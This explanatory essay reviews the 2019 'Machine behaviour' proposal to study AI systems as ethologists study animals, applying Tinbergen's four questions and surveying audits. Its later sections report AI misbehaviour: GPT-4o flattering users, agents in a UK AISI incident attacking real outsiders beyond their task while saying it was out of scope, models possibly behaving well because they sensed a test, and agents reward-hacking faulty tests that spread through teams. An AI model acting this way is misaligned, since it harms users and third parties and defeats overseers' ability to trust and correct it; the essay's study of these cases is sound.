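# "Machine behaviour" (Rahwan et al., Nature, 2019): the proposal to study AI systems as ethologists study animals

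## What did the paper propose, and where did the idea come from?

Machine behaviour is the study of how intelligent machines behave, by observation and experiment, much as biologists study animals. The proposal to make it a separate field reached a wide scientific readership in April 2019, when the computational social scientist Iyad Rahwan and 22 co-authors published the review article "Machine behaviour" in *Nature*. They asked scientists to treat machines that run on artificial intelligence as "a class of actors" with their own behaviour patterns and ecology, instead of as engineering artefacts.

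"Machine behaviour" used "AI agent" for any algorithm that makes decisions, simple or complex, so a credit-scoring formula counted as well as a driverless car. (In 2026 the phrase usually means a model that acts over many steps with tools.) In a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Rahwan was asked where the lower limit lay. He offered the rule of thumb that the field is for machines whose behaviour nobody can fully derive from their design. A washing machine has behaviour, but its designers can predict nearly all of it, including breakdowns. A crude program that reposts other people's messages may be far less predictable once it interacts with people and other programs.

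The model for the proposal is ethology, the branch of biology that studies animal behaviour, especially in natural settings. Its founders, Nikolaas Tinbergen, Konrad Lorenz and Karl von Frisch, shared a Nobel Prize in 1973. Ethologists watch what animals do, then change one thing and watch again. Tinbergen, for instance, showed gull chicks cardboard heads with differently coloured spots on the bill and counted the pecks. He learned what triggers a chick's begging without dissecting any chicks. He also sorted explanations of behaviour into four kinds, which Rahwan and his colleagues adapted to machines.

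### From Harvard Yard to Nature

Rahwan dates the idea to an afternoon in October 2017, when he and Manuel Cebrian, a colleague at the MIT Media Lab, were sitting in Harvard Yard looking for a way to describe their interdisciplinary research. Rahwan had been working on the Moral Machine, an experiment on how a self-driving car should choose between harms to different people. He was also a friend of Iain Couzin, a leading specialist in animal behaviour, and he told Quanta Magazine that he began to wonder why Couzin was not studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied algorithms.

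Rahwan and Cebrian presented the idea to general readers in a Nautilus essay, *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*. They compared AI research to a world in which only physiologists studied human behaviour, from the workings of the body to the stock market. Almost the only people studying AI systems, they wrote, were the computer scientists and roboticists who built them.

The definition of ethology changed between the Nautilus essay and the Nature review. In the essay, ethologists can study animals without attending to physiology or biochemistry, and researchers of machine behaviour can likewise study machines without looking inside them. In the review, ethology integrates physiology and biochemistry with ecology and evolution, and the authors wanted to study algorithms together with their social surroundings. By this definition, an account that leaves out a machine's internal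 workings is incomplete. Rahwan seems to have stayed closer to the earlier view. Months after the review appeared, he was still telling Quanta that the observable characteristics of these machines matter most.

In *Closing the AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint from the same group, Epstein, Payne and colleagues (2018) tried to measure what they called the "AI knowledge gap", meaning that the number of AI systems grows faster than the number of studies of how those systems behave. The Nautilus essay had illustrated the gap with a chart captioned "Hypothesized divergence". For the preprint, the group searched the abstracts of all 7,241 papers from 1987 to 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. They counted a paper as creating a model if its abstract contained "new", "novel", "we propose" or "we introduce". They counted it as studying existing models if its abstract contained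 "we study", "we examine", "we compare" or "we analyze" and none of the first set of terms. The cumulative total of the first kind grew much larger than that of the second.

Epstein and colleagues called this "proxy evidence", but it is weak even as a proxy. The rule for sorting papers favours the result, because a study that reported "new evidence" about an old system would count among the creators. "We analyze" may refer to a theorem rather than to behaviour. The choice of conference matters more, since NIPS exists largely to publish new methods. The preprint lists three model examples of behavioural research, on racial bias in search advertising, errors in facial analysis and price discrimination by online shops, and all three were published outside NIPS. The gap may well have been real, but a count of this kind would have shown one even if it were not.

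The group's remedy was TuringBox, an online marketplace for testing algorithms. Contributors would upload algorithms, or scripts that gave access to commercial ones. Examiners, many of them social scientists with little programming experience, would choose some algorithms, feed them data through a simple interface and compare the outputs. Contributors and examiners would earn reputation rather than money. Each test combined a stimulus, a system and a measure of what the system did. *TuringBox*, a 2018 AI conference paper by Epstein, Payne and colleagues, described two demonstrations. One checked whether commercial image-recognition services treated photographs differently according to the body type of the person shown. The other swapped single words in a large body of text, such as "white" for "black", and measured how much the swaps changed the scores given by programs that rate the emotional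 tone of text.

According to the TuringBox website, the name alludes to the boxes in which researchers of the 1930s studied animals under tight control. This is an odd reference for a project inspired by ethology, whose founders preferred to watch animals living their ordinary lives. An undated copy of the site says it is "not yet a functional site" and that a full version is coming soon. The full version seems never to have launched. The MIT Media Lab has archived the project, and its *TuringBox* page lists Rahwan, Cebrian and several of their collaborators as former members. Rahwan moved to Berlin in the summer of 2019 to direct the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

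His departure cannot have helped, but the incentives also look doubtful. Reputation points were unlikely to attract a company with a secret news-ranking algorithm, though they might attract a graduate student with a new classifier. Secret algorithms were a large part of the problem. The designers hoped that firms would join to show that their products were free of bias, but firms that suspected their products were biased would not have had this reason to join.

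### The authors

Nature received the review on 20 September 2018 and published it online on 24 April 2019. Of the 23 authors, five worked at the MIT Media Lab and six in university departments of computing or engineering. Eight were academics in economics, sociology, political science, psychology, cognitive science or anthropology, and Couzin was the only author with a post in animal behaviour. The other three worked at companies whose products researchers in the field would want to study: Ece Kamar at Microsoft Research, Isabel Kloumann at Facebook AI and Hugo Larochelle at Google Brain.

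Rahwan told Quanta why the list mattered. A psychologist who studies people is seen as a serious scientist, he said, but colleagues may think it less important to study the machines that people deal with. A name would help make the work legitimate, and so would the signatures of people "of high stature" in the older disciplines. The paper was partly an attempt to recruit researchers, and it reads like one because it reports no experiment of its own and spends most of its length showing how much existing work could be grouped under one heading.

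### Why study machines from the outside?

Rahwan and colleagues gave three motivations for the field. Algorithms were already widespread, ranking news, setting prices, scoring borrowers, trading shares, directing police patrols, informing parole decisions and matching couples. They were also opaque, and their effects on people, good or bad, were hard to predict.

Algorithms can be opaque for several reasons, which call for different responses. Some are trade secrets, so outsiders see only their inputs and outputs. Others are open to inspection but too complex to understand. The code that trains a neural network may be short, but even the network's makers don't understand the trained result. And even if a program were public and easy to read, it could still do things that nobody could have foreseen from its code when it interacts with a market or with other programs.

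In Nautilus, Rahwan and Cebrian had gone further, citing Alan Turing and Alonzo Church as having shown that nobody can guarantee certain properties of a program without running it. This overstates the result, which is that no single procedure can settle such questions for every possible program. Engineers do prove particular programs correct without running them, and watching a program for a month cannot show that it will always work correctly. The Nature review is better for leaving this argument out.

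A machine's effects are hard to predict because people react to it. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the co-authors, pointed out in *Is a Robot just another "Animal"?* (2019), a short piece for the French research agency CNRS, that even when we know from the code exactly what a machine will do, we don't know how humans will respond, since humans "are not programmable", or how their response will change the machine in turn. We can find that out only through experiments. Scale also makes prediction harder, since a false story may have no effect if it reaches a few voters but a large effect if it spreads across a social network.

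"Machine behaviour" argued that computer scientists and engineers seldom receive formal training in experimental method, sampling, or drawing causal conclusions from non-experimental data. It also argued that behavioural scientists often cannot judge whether an AI technique suits its task. Rahwan and Cebrian, computer scientists themselves, had admitted in Nautilus that collaborators from the social sciences often found the pair's first research questions ill-formed.

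AI researchers mostly judge a system by benchmarks, standard tasks with a score attached, such as the share of images that a program labels correctly. A benchmark measures whether the system is getting better at its intended job, but it doesn't capture behaviour that nobody thought to score. "Machine behaviour" proposed that scientists from other fields help study this unscored behaviour. Rahwan gave Quanta the example of a future in which self-driving cars have eliminated some 90 per cent of fatal accidents. Among the remaining deaths, one manufacturer's cars kill far fewer passengers than its rivals' cars do, but twice as many pedestrians.

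Suppose that the cars of two manufacturers each kill 30 people a year. The first maker's cars kill 20 passengers and 10 pedestrians, and the second's kill 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians. A regulator who looks only at total deaths will pass both, and will miss that the second maker's cars have, by design or by accident, shifted risk from passengers to pedestrians. An economist could find this pattern in accident records without knowing how the cars work, but would also have to check whether the second maker's cars simply spend more time in crowded cities. Rahwan and his colleagues wanted behavioural scientists to make this kind of inference.

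The two approaches are less distinct than the review suggests. Once somebody has noticed the pattern, a safety agency can add pedestrian deaths to its tests, and the behavioural finding becomes a benchmark. So the approaches differ mainly in who chooses what to measure, and whether they choose before or after watching the machine at work.

### Does calling machines actors let people off the hook?

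Rahwan himself raised the best-known objection to the paper's language. He told Quanta that Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, opposes giving machines agency because she thinks it takes agency and responsibility away from people who may be misbehaving.

That is a fair report of Bryson's view, though she states it as a general argument about law, not as a reply to the Nature paper. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), she reasoned that people are responsible for an artefact by default because, by definition, people made it. Machine learning doesn't change this, she argued, because somebody still chooses the algorithm and the data and decides when the system is ready for release. Law works mainly by deterrence, and no fine or prison term can deter a program that has no social standing to lose and no finite life to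 waste. Holding the AI itself accountable would therefore create "the ultimate shell company", a legal person that exists to absorb blame. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2025), written with Katie Evans and Scott Robbins, Bryson extended the argument to the word "collaboration", saying that a machine may have some freedom over means but a human always chooses its ends.

"Machine behaviour" argues that studying a machine's behaviour does not imply that the machine has independent agency or bears moral responsibility. If a dog bites someone, we hold the owner responsible, but it is still useful to study how dogs behave so that we can predict bites. Rahwan et al. had already made this comparison in Nautilus.

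This seems right as a defence of the research, and Bryson's own chapter supports it. She accepts that investigators can treat even the most obscure system as a black box and test how its outputs vary with its inputs, which is much of what a machine behaviourist does. Such tests can make it easier to assign blame, because a company can hardly claim to be surprised by a fault that outsiders have already documented.

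A dog is still a poor analogy for a machine, partly because nobody designed dogs. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises a similar comparison by the philosopher John Sullins on the ground that machines are the direct product of human intervention. A dog also usually has one owner, whereas a driverless car has a manufacturer, software suppliers, an operator and perhaps a passenger who ignored a warning. Both differences make people more responsible than the analogy suggests, and the second makes it harder to say who is responsible.

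Bryson's worry applies more to the rhetoric. Rahwan told Quanta that machines increasingly "have agency", and a few minutes later that behaviour does not imply agency in the sense of free will. A careful reader can reconcile the two remarks. Publicists at Couzin's university, the University of Konstanz, were less careful. Their announcement, *Machine Behaviour unveiled in Nature*, turned the proposal to study AI systems as actors into the claim that they should "no longer be viewed as human-made objects", and attributed that claim to the paper. The paper does not make it, and states outright that the human stakeholders are ultimately responsible for any harm.

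### Was the field new?

"Machine behaviour" opens with a quotation from *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), in which the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon asked whether there could be a science of artificial objects as there is of natural ones. The paper presents its field as an answer. It also cites a 1981 lecture by the computer scientist Robin Milner whose title contains the phrase "machine-behaviour". Milner, however, wanted to describe in formal logic what an observer can tell about a machine from outside, which is a matter of proof rather than experiment. Rahwan told Quanta that his group had "coined this term", but Milner had used it 38 years earlier.

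In a revised manuscript that predates the printed version, Rahwan and colleagues announced a "new interdisciplinary field" and a "new class of actors", and did not cite Milner. The printed introduction omits both uses of "new" and cites him. The authors or their editors seem to have had doubts about claiming novelty, but the change may only be house style, since the closing section of the printed review still calls for a new field.

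Much more recent work poses a more serious challenge. The review itself lists communities that were already studying the unintended effects of algorithms, including human–computer interaction, safety engineering, science and technology studies, and a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Much of the research it presents as exemplary came from people who had not used the label "machine behaviour".

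Rahwan largely conceded this, telling Quanta Magazine that he and his co-authors had labelled a field more than they had invented one. Bonnefon argued that no discipline starts from scratch, and that many scientists had studied animal behaviour well before it became a discipline of its own. He expected the new discipline to make it easier for researchers already working on machines to recognise one another and cooperate. That claim is modest and defensible, but it means the label succeeds only if these scattered researchers adopt it, or at least begin to read each other's work because of it.

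## How do Tinbergen's four questions apply to machines?

The question of why a bird sings has four kinds of answer. Lengthening spring days change the bird's hormones, which act on the brain circuits that drive its vocal organ. The bird learned the song when young by listening to adults. Singing wards off rivals and attracts mates. And the bird descends from ancestors that sang. These answers are complementary, since someone who knew only how young birds learn to sing would still not know why the species sings.

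Tinbergen set out the four questions in 1963, in an article for Konrad Lorenz's sixtieth birthday. He called them causation, ontogeny, survival value and evolution, and Rahwan and colleagues call them mechanism, development, function and evolution. According to Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, three of them came from the biologist Julian Huxley, and Tinbergen added ontogeny. Ethologists of the time mostly studied causation, and few thought serious experiments could test survival value. Rahwan and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in 2019. Computer scientists had learned a lot about the mechanisms and development of AI systems but had paid less attention to their function and evolution.

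Function and evolution are easy to confuse because both concern why a behaviour exists. Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions*, a textbook chapter, separates them with the example of a song that first evolved to claim territory but now attracts mates.

Tinbergen left the four questions as a list. Nesse (2019), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges them in a two-by-two table. One axis separates proximate explanations of how a trait works from ultimate, or evolutionary, explanations of why it exists, a distinction the biologist Ernst Mayr had made famous. The other separates a static view of the trait as it is from a dynamic view of the sequence that led to it. The machine version of the table cites a form that Nesse published in 2013, though its caption credits the layout to Tinbergen.

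| | Static view: the behaviour now | Dynamic view: the sequence that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate: how a type of machine works | Mechanism: what triggers and generates the behaviour | Development: how the machine acquires the behaviour |
| Ultimate: why a type of machine behaves this way | Function: which consequences make the behaviour persist | Evolution: how the behaviour arose and spread |

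An animal's mechanisms are the nerves, hormones and muscles behind a behaviour, together with the stimuli that trigger it. A machine's mechanisms are its algorithm and its surroundings. A poker program may bet as it does because of how it represents the state of the game or weighs possible continuations. A driverless car's lane changes depend on its driving algorithm, how finely its sensors resolve objects and how quickly its steering responds, so the same software could drive differently in another car.

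Animals develop behaviour by growing, learning and imitating. Engineers may build a behaviour into a machine, for instance by setting how fast a network adjusts to its errors. They may also shape it through training data. An image classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled, and its mistakes depend partly on which photographs the engineers chose. A machine may also learn from its own experience. Rahwan and colleagues cite a trading program that was rewarded in training for long-term profit and learned peculiar short-term strategies from the market's response to its trades.

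The function of an animal's behaviour is what it contributes to survival and reproduction. "Machine behaviour" replaces this, for machines, with the consequences that make a behaviour persist. A profitable trading strategy spreads because developers take it to their next employer or rivals work out how it operates. A social media feed that maximises engagement may enclose users in "filter bubbles", where they see mostly what they already agree with. But a site that stopped maximising engagement might lose its audience to one that carried on, so the market can preserve filter bubbles even if nobody wants them.

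Evolutionary history explains traits that present needs don't explain. The bones of the human hand make more sense once we know that the hand evolved from the fin of a fish. Similarly, early choices in microprocessor design still influence computers, and the tradition of neural networks makes some new algorithms easier to develop than others. An algorithm may use a feature of its data merely because that feature was important to an early success.

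### An example: chatbots that flatter

Rahwan and colleagues did not discuss sycophancy, the researchers' term for flattery by chatbots, so applying their scheme to it is only an illustration. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

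The question of mechanism is what produced the flattery in a given conversation. Part of the mechanism must lie in the trained network, but OpenAI has not said where. Part may lie in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. OpenAI changed the prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage while it prepared the full withdrawal. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after, and pointed to changes in wording that could have caused the flattery. This is weak evidence that the old prompt was the cause, because an instruction not to flatter can suppress a habit that came from training.

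We know more about development. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the company's reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report any test that removed the changes one at a time.

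Flattery probably also helped this version of the model replace its predecessor. In OpenAI's A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. After two days of wider use, the company decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and selection then worked against it.

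The evolutionary answer begins with the model's lineage. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, and it judged new versions partly by what users liked. Its safety checks had concentrated on harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch harm the model might do to well-meaning ones. A fuller answer would compare chatbots from several companies. Taborsky recounts that Tinbergen recommended comparing species to learn whether they behave alike because of common descent or because each adapted separately. If rival chatbots flatter in the same way, they may have learned to do so from the same data, in which case better data might fix the problem. Or their makers may have found independently that users reward praise, which better data would not change.

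Almost all of this comes from OpenAI's own account, and the company had reason to present the episode as a fixable slip in its procedures.

### Can development and evolution be kept apart?

In this story, users' approval appears under development as a training signal and under function as a test result. Rahwan and colleagues similarly place software updates under two questions. They mention upgrades that designers send to a machine after its release as part of development, and under evolution they imagine a "mutation" in one driverless car that an update spreads instantly to millions of others.

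In animals, changes within an individual's lifetime, such as what a bird learns, usually count as development, while changes in a species over generations count as evolution. An updated car has had no offspring, so the update can be seen as a change in an individual car or as a trait spreading through the fleet. The review's wording makes the problem worse. Its text defines development in animals as the way an individual acquires a behaviour, but its table applies the question to "a type of machine", and in zoology, how a type of animal acquired a behaviour is a question about evolution.

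It would help if researchers treated each released version as a generation, so that training counts as development and the change from one version to the next counts as evolution. The April update would then be a new generation that acquired its flattery in training and was withdrawn within days. Changes in a chatbot's behaviour that come from its stored memory of one user would also count as development. This convention works for products with distinct releases, but works badly for a shop's recommendation algorithm that adjusts itself after every purchase.

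Biologists have a milder form of the same difficulty. Taborsky argues that Tinbergen's scheme contains a logical error. Ontogeny cannot be a separate level of analysis, because it affects fitness, has its own mechanisms and evolves, and survival value is part of what drives evolution, not an alternative to it. Tinbergen knew this and called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". It has lasted because it is useful. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on human evolution, still treats it as the standard tool because many disputes dissolve once the parties see that they are answering different questions. The machine version does fairly well by that test. An engineer who blames the thumbs-up signal for flattery and an economist who blames competition for users may both be right.

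### What is fitness when companies do the selecting?

Rahwan and colleagues acknowledged that machines evolve differently from animals. Most animals inherit from two parents in a single event, whereas a program can draw on any number of sources. Open-source sharing speeds this copying, while patents and privacy laws restrict it. Companies can also bring back an earlier version of a program, which has no equivalent in nature. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day.

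The biggest difference between animals and machines is that machines have designers. Natural selection explains how useful traits arise without anyone intending them. If an engineer intended a trait, we can ask the engineer, and selection adds little to the explanation. Selection becomes useful when a model does something its designers didn't intend, such as flattering users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company's specification for its models has a section against sycophancy. The signals the designers chose to reward may explain the flattery, since their stated wishes cannot.

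It is less clear what fitness would mean for a machine. Biologists can count offspring. For a chatbot, one might count copies, users, revenue or later models that inherit its methods, but these measures can diverge, since a free model may win many users and still lose money. Rahwan and colleagues say that the success of the institutions that build or use AI ultimately drives the process. But a company's success tells us little about any single behaviour of its product. A chatbot that flatters its users may prosper because it is cheap or comes with office software, and the flattery may contribute nothing. Unless somebody shows that flattery itself brings users back, calling it fit means only that it has persisted.

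Tinbergen answered the same doubt about animals with experiments. Gulls carry broken eggshells away from the nest after their chicks hatch. Tinbergen and his colleagues left shells beside some eggs and not others, and predators found more of the eggs that had shells nearby. An A/B test is a close counterpart, since a company varies the model and counts what users do. OpenAI's April update passed its test but failed over a weekend in public use. The test had measured the wrong thing, or measured it too briefly. The company admitted, in a passage that Willison (2025) copied to his blog, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Tinbergen had warned, as Taborsky notes, that the ultimate test of survival value is survival in the natural environment.

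### Watching from outside and looking inside

Rahwan's emphasis on observable behaviour fits awkwardly with Tinbergen's question about mechanism. "Machine behaviour" calls for continued work on interpretability, which explains a model's outputs by examining its internal workings, and notes that scientists can dissect and modify an AI system more thoroughly than many living things. Yet Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that a massively important aspect of machines "has nothing to do with how they're built".

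These positions are compatible up to a point, because an outside observer can discover part of a mechanism. Tinbergen used cardboard heads to find which stimulus sets off a chick's pecking. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment on image-recognition networks. Researchers showed the networks pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and the networks relied more on texture. Later work suggested that this preference comes from the training data rather than the networks' architecture. The experiment identified a cue that drives the behaviour and gave other researchers a specific question about its development, but it didn't show how the networks compute their answers.

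The paper's first author is Zhonghao He, and its senior authors are Anna Ivanova and Grace Lindsay. They adapt Tinbergen's four questions from Rahwan and colleagues for interpretability researchers. They note that these researchers already study mechanism. For development, they ask which data, architecture and training methods gave a network its behaviour. For evolution, they ask which incentives and technical trends shaped the dominant models. For function, they ask why some features of models win out over others.

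Tinbergen is a small part of the paper, which is organised by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes, by what procedure, and with what physical parts. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, in decimal or binary, using gears or silicon. The paper argues that interpretability research has concentrated too much on the parts. Researchers want to find the circuits behind deception, for instance, but it is doubtful whether anyone has yet described deception well enough to know what the circuits should explain.

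They also have trouble separating development from evolution. They list training data under development, but soon afterwards call a study "evolutionary" because it explains language models by their training task, predicting the next word. On the second view, training counts as evolution, and only what a model learns within a conversation counts as development.

Inspecting a network's internals also has limits. He and colleagues note that a network may compensate when researchers disable one component, and that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a finding about one model may not hold for another. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) adds that behaviour rarely comes from the model alone once engineers have connected it to memory, planning and tools. Inspecting the network therefore covers only part of such a system.

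People who watch such agents can run many copies from identical starting conditions, an advantage ethologists lack. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers did this with an AI agent called Eko, running 13 copies for 30 hours each on a virtual island without giving it a goal. From the recordings they compiled an ethogram, the catalogue of recurring behaviours that field biologists draw up for an unfamiliar species. Eko also wrote down reasons and goals in English, and the researchers recorded these as part of its behaviour, which is sensible because a stated reason may not be the actual cause.

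### Neither people nor animals

Observers are tempted to treat a machine that gives reasons in English as a person. Rahwan and colleagues warned against reading human traits (anthropomorphism) or animal traits (zoomorphism) into machines, because machines may have forms of intelligence unlike any in nature. But they also write of mutations, and of "predator–prey dynamics" between people who fool AI systems and developers who respond. Rahwan hoped for more such parallels, and told Quanta that a machine equivalent of colony collapse or speciation might help people detect problems earlier. When the interviewer asked about behaviour with no biological parallel, he suggested that the field might begin by sorting machines into classes, as naturalists sort butterflies, and develop theories later. This seems safer even where a parallel exists, since the parallel is only a guess until somebody tests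 it on the machines.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the opposite error of judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Critics say, for example, that deep learning needs far more examples than people do. Google's Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000. Buckner replies that people usually undercount human experience. An infant who plays with a toy for ten minutes, taking in ten images a second, gets 6,000 views of what seems to be one example. The brain may replay those views many times during sleep, so a fair count might run to tens of thousands.

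This only narrows the gap, because successive views of one toy are nearly identical, and Buckner admits that it is hard to say which features of human learning should be counted. He is more persuasive about explanations. People also give reasons for their actions that miss the real causes, so it is unfair to criticise only machines for being opaque. Buckner left language out of his argument, but the same caution applies to chatbots. Before calling them more servile than people, someone should measure how often people tell others what they want to hear, as shop assistants may do with customers.

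These warnings depend on a distinction between life and machines. Josh Bongard, a co-author of the 2019 review, and Michael Levin argue in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021) that this distinction is breaking down. Brain implants join living tissue to electronics. Evolutionary algorithms generate random designs, score them, and replace the worst with altered copies of the rest. Engineers have used them to produce jet engines, robots and synthetic organisms. Bongard and Levin use "machine behavior" to mean a field where artificial life, machine learning and bioengineering meet, which differs from the study of news feeds and trading programs.

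Bongard and Levin concede that machines still differ from living bodies in one respect. The cells, tissues and organs of a body each pursue their own goals, while the parts of a machine seldom work against the whole as cancer cells do. Still, if they are right, critics can no longer dismiss the comparison with animals just because animals evolve and people design machines. But their examples are unusual machines, and a person still generally chooses the criterion for which designs survive, as OpenAI chose the reward signals for its chatbot. Explaining what these machines do, unlike explaining birdsong, therefore still requires considering human aims.

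## What have studies of single machines, groups of machines and machines with people found?

Rahwan and colleagues sorted research by scale as well as by question. Individual-scale studies look at one machine, collective-scale studies at machines interacting with each other, and hybrid-scale studies at machines interacting with people. The researchers compared this to studying a species, then the interactions among its members, then its interactions with its wider environment. Any of Tinbergen's four questions can come up at any scale, though most of the studies below address mechanism. Mechanism is easier to test, because an experimenter can quickly change what triggers a behaviour but can't easily rerun a product's history.

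### Single machines

Studies of a single machine either compare its behaviour across conditions (within-machine) or compare it with other machines in the same condition (between-machine). Suppose an advertising platform shows a job advert mostly to men. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by changing it and resubmitting the advert (within-machine), or test whether the platform is unusual by submitting the original advert to rival platforms (between-machine).

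*Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, used both designs. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by gender and skin type. They sent the portraits to commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. All three were right about nine times in ten overall, so a benchmark that reported only a single accuracy score would have made them look accurate. But their error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

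The African portraits might have been worse photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, and the gap remained. They could not establish its cause from outside. Unbalanced training photographs were an obvious possible cause, but checking this required studying the systems' development, and the companies kept their training data secret. Official portraits are also posed and well lit, so error rates on ordinary snapshots may have been different. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test later in 2018, all three companies had released versions that made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women.

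A more recent case arose by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

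In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation to find out why the model had done this. They restarted the run just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

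After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

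This is good evidence for Rahwan's emphasis on observed behaviour, because a tester who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have predicted its behaviour incorrectly.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where the models could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 carried an attack through to its final stage in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 per cent or less, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

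Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but probably for different reasons. In Opus 5.5's written reasoning, the reasons for not attacking were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. In GPT-5.5's, they were mostly practical obstacles, so it might well attack if somebody removed them. The two models would look equally safe if judged by attack rates alone.

The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it respects the limits people set), but the newer models did so much more often and may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra presents a different problem, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools had returned fabricated results. Field biologists can watch animals from a hide, but nobody has yet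 found a reliable way to test these models without their noticing. The study also covers only cybersecurity challenges. The researchers suspect that training which favours finishing the task is to blame, but they lacked the information about training needed to check.

### Groups of machines

Rahwan and colleagues argued that a machine's behaviour may make little sense until we look at the group. A trading program that sells when prices fall may be prudent on its own, but if thousands of programs follow the same rule, each sale can trigger the next. They mentioned "flash crashes", sudden market collapses that interacting algorithms can cause, and asked whether such programs could produce a larger crisis.

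*Machine behaviour* cites a 2017 study of Wikipedia by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, *Even Good Bots Fight*, as its example of collective behaviour outside the laboratory. Wikipedia's bots are simple programs that do chores such as correcting spelling and updating links. The researchers counted how often one editor undid another's work over ten years in 13 language editions. On the English edition, each bot undid another bot's edits 105 times on average over the decade, compared with about three times for human editors. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one, although many of the bots did the same jobs in each language. This suggests that the bots' behaviour depended on their surroundings as well as their code.

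The word "fight" was a mistake, or at least premature. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker examined the same kind of data later in 2017 and concluded that the great majority of these reversals were routine maintenance. If people rename a page twice, for example, two bots may each correctly update the same link, and the later update can look like an attack on the earlier one. The logs recorded how often bots undid each other but not whether they disagreed, so the idea of conflict came from the comparison with quarrelling animals. Rahwan and colleagues, who cite the Wikipedia study, warned in 2019 against attributing animal traits to machines in this way.

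Wikipedia's bots followed fixed rules and could not learn from each other. The review suggested that more sophisticated machines might show "social learning", as animals do when they pick up behaviour by watching others, and that this could change human and machine "culture". Vaid (2026) tested something close to this in 17 preregistered experiments on AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

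Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

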